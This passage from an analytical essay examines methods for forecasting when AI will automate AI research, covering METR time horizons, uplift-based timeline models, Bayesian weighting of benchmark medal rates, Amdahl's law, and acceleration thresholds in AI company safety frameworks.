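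*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left that the model could not do. The growth rate is also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 197 days over the full record, but every 131 days since 2023.

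These uncertainties greatly affect an extrapolation. The table starts from Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours).

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | July 2026 | October 2026 |

Later models have been even harder to measure. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the results were roughly on trend. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows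 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

Even with a precise horizon, we could not forecast a date without knowing what horizon automation requires. Lifland and Jurkovic, who also built a forecast from time horizons, disagreed about this by a factor of 80. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years of work on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The difference is 6.3 doublings, which would take more than two years at the faster rate.

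They also had to guess the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. This sounds like a mild assumption, but if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In those runs of the simulation, the horizon becomes infinite by December 2028 whether it started at 15 seconds or 15 hours, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on the data. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed this curve because doublings seemed to have sped up in 2024, and because the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

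In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland revised both models and added an analysis of how much this assumption matters. The median moved from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon model and from 2028 to 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland's overall forecast had been 2030 from the start, because it allowed for factors outside the models.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were in the flat range would overstate how easily they will progress to longer tasks.

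The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is perhaps two or three times shorter than on the suite. A model with a 12-hour horizon on the suite would have a horizon of about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on the companies' internal tasks, a gap of five or six doublings. Kaggle contests are very easy to check, so a forecaster should expect agents' performance on them to be well ahead of their performance on ordinary research work.

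### Forecasting from measured speed-ups

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

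Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

months remaining = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>now</sub> − 1))

Here *d* is the doubling time in months, *U*<sub>now</sub> is the present uplift and *U*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at which coding counts as automated. Kokotajlo estimated *d* at 5 months, *U*<sub>now</sub> at 2 and *U*<sub>AC</sub> at 20. With these values, automating coding takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

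The present uplift is the weak point of the forecast. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to about September 2027.

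AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, both with much wider ranges.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they interpret it as showing that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best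 human team working without AI.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
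| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of these methods uses medal rates or RE-Bench. The forecasters who once started from an AI research benchmark now start from estimates of how much AI speeds up the research itself, so they no longer have to guess the size of several gaps.

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest influence on the new forecast. Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were 1.3 or 3 times the historical one. If part of the acceleration came from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, extrapolating from the past year would make a 2027 date seem more likely than it is.

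### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores can at least be checked. At the start of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 72%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster in a survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. Measured in log-odds, forecasters predicted about twice the real progress (a rise of 1.05, compared with an actual rise of 0.51). Some had reasoned that AI companies train hard for this benchmark, and others that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

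*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Cotra made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon to grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which was more than half of that growth measured in doublings. The AI Futures Project's 4% was a similar surprise, if METR's estimate is about right.

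Benchmark forecasters have not been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, but their record mostly tests how well they predict scores, which is the easier half of the problem. We can compare a predicted SWE-bench score with the real one a year later, but nobody can yet check an estimate of the time between saturating a benchmark and automating research, because no company has automated research. A method could therefore do well in every backtest and still be years off on when research will be automated.

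### How far a medal rate should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a single observation deserves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI systems will automate AI research within two years, and then learns that an agent has reached an 80% medal rate. The rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if automation is near) / P(observation if it is not)

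Suppose the forecaster thinks an 80% medal rate had a probability of 0.95 if automation is near and 0.70 if it is not. (All probabilities in this example are illustrative, and no study has measured them.) The old odds that automation is near are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 0.58, which is a probability of 37%.

The forecast moves by only seven points because the observation was likely under both views. People who think automated research is a long way off can still expect agents to excel at Kaggle contests. They might point to AutoML, which beat 99% of entrants in some contests years before AI led any substantial share of research.

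A medal rate below 80% would have changed the forecast much more, cutting it from 30% to about 7%, because that result had a probability of 0.05 if automation is near and 0.30 if it is not. Competition results therefore provide stronger evidence against imminent automation than for it, and they become much less useful once agents have passed the test.

Most benchmark scores rise together when general ability improves, so after the first few benchmarks, the rest add very little evidence. A forecaster who treated ten benchmarks as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, would raise a 30% probability to 90% by counting much of the same evidence repeatedly.

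Stronger evidence would be something that is unlikely unless automation is near. The table gives some candidates, again with invented probabilities.

| Observation | Probability if automation is near | Probability if it is not | Ratio | A 30% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best medal rate reaches 80% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 37% |
| Undirected agents regularly win new live contests | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 46% |
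| Outside raters find that AI leads over half of a company's AI research | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Agents match researchers on open-ended projects, graded blind | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 77% |

The bottom row has the largest effect because the observation, though unlikely even if automation is near, would be much less likely if automation were far away. Readers may reasonably disagree with the numbers, but writing them down shows where the disagreement is. Someone who thinks a high medal rate should change our minds a great deal has to argue that it would have been improbable if automation were far away.

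### From medal rates to thresholds for acceleration

This asymmetry helps explain how AI companies have used such tests in their safety frameworks. A company mainly needs reassurance that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, and a low score provides it. OpenAI reported MLE-bench results in its system cards, the safety documents published with new models, for o1 in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. A high score is less useful for this purpose because it shows that the model is no longer safely below the threshold, but not whether the model has crossed it.

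Anthropic's current framework instead sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for a model to meet this threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in a filing before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

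This threshold is much closer to what people fear than a medal rate is, but faster progress shows up only after the automation that causes it. The words "or expect" allow an earlier warning only if the company has evidence on which to base an expectation, and benchmarks could still provide some of that evidence.

Safety evaluations still include competition-style tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, its own tests included a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. But METR relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. With that many scores, any one contest-based benchmark can affect the conclusion only slightly.

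### When only part of research speeds up

A forecaster who is confident that agents will master competition-like work still has to ask what this does to research as a whole. Suppose that half of research resembles a competition and that AI makes this half ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8 times faster

If AI instantly did the work that takes up half of research time, research would go twice as fast. Doing that work ten times faster would already provide most of this gain.

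The law also gives a minimum for the share of the work that AI speeds up, based on the overall speedup. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project infers from METR's report, that share is at least 1 − 1/1.7, or 41%. At exactly 41%, AI would have to do its share instantly, so the real share is probably a good deal higher. This bound is rough because the pace of progress also depends on computing power, but it makes it unlikely that AI helps with only a small part of research.

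Experiments can measure the speed-up for a particular kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear metric, much like a competition, so the result is little evidence about research that lacks one. The pilot also does not measure how either model compares with having no AI.

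Amdahl's law assumes that the slow half stays slow and the same size. Toner and colleagues describe three other possibilities, and the four differ in what happens to the work that AI cannot yet do.

| Model | The work AI cannot yet do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | Stays as it is and limits the pace | Manageable progress, with people closely involved |
| Explosion | Falls to AI as faster research removes each bottleneck | Research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
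| Fizzle | Shrinks, but more research effort yields too little new capability | Highly automated research and an early plateau |
| Expanding pie | Gives way to new kinds of work that only people can do | Possibly very rapid progress, with people still central |

A forecaster with noisy measurements of only two or three rounds of AI improvement could easily confuse an explosion with a fizzle. Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a second improvement, and so on. If each improvement is 70% as large as the last, they add up to 3.3 times the first (1/(1 − 0.7)), and then progress from this source runs out. If each is 10% larger than the last, they keep growing until something else limits them.

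Davidson divides this loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings show the first stage is much stronger than expected. For the second, the roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, though a shortage could still matter later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would depend on building bigger computers.

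Evidence for the expanding pie would appear in researchers' daily work. Toner and colleagues suggest recording whether people keep taking on new kinds of hard-to-automate work as AI takes over their old tasks. If they do, a rising share of automated tasks could be misleading, because the list of tasks is growing too. Medal rates can't distinguish any of the four models from the others, since agents could win every contest under all of them.

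### Questions that test autonomous research

A forecaster can avoid much of this chain of inference by asking about autonomous research directly. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that a team of AI agents will choose its own research agenda and do better model research than a human-led team with the same time and computing power. Because both teams have equal resources, the agents can't win just by using more of them. The agents must also choose their own research question, which a competition organiser would otherwise supply. An AI team that won under these conditions would show abilities that medal rates don't measure.

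The prediction still does not specify how good the human team must be, whether the humans may use AI, or who decides which research is better. It also matters how many projects are compared, since a single win could be luck and would mean much less than a majority of wins over twenty projects. Vague terms have already caused trouble for the State of AI Report, which predicted for 2025–26 that open-ended agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish. Discoveries were reported from three systems, but people disagreed about their significance, so the prediction counted as partly correct. Of the report's 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses. That record is hard to interpret as a measure of forecasting skill because the predictions came without probabilities.

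Other questions could build on tests that somebody has already run, which gives forecasters a starting point and a likely judge.

| Question for the end of 2027 | Where things stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will METR's staff find an evaluation designed by an AI system useful? | They found none useful in November |
| Will METR conclude that a model can fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks? | It thought this unlikely for Claude Mythos 5 in June |
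| Will Anthropic rate any of its AI research and development as fully autonomous? | It rated none that way in August |
| Will an AI team beat a human-led team on equal time and compute, having set its own agenda? | The State of AI Report will grade its prediction in 2027 |

The METR question about evaluations is particularly good. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring. The people who judge the result would have to use it, and the test is cheap enough to repeat for every new model.

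Forecasters can also use these questions to check whether their beliefs are consistent. Someone who gives a 60% chance to fully automated AI research by the end of 2027 should give at least a 60% chance to an AI system designing one useful evaluation by then, provided METR runs the test again. A forecaster who thinks 60% is too high for the evaluation should also lower the forecast for full automation.
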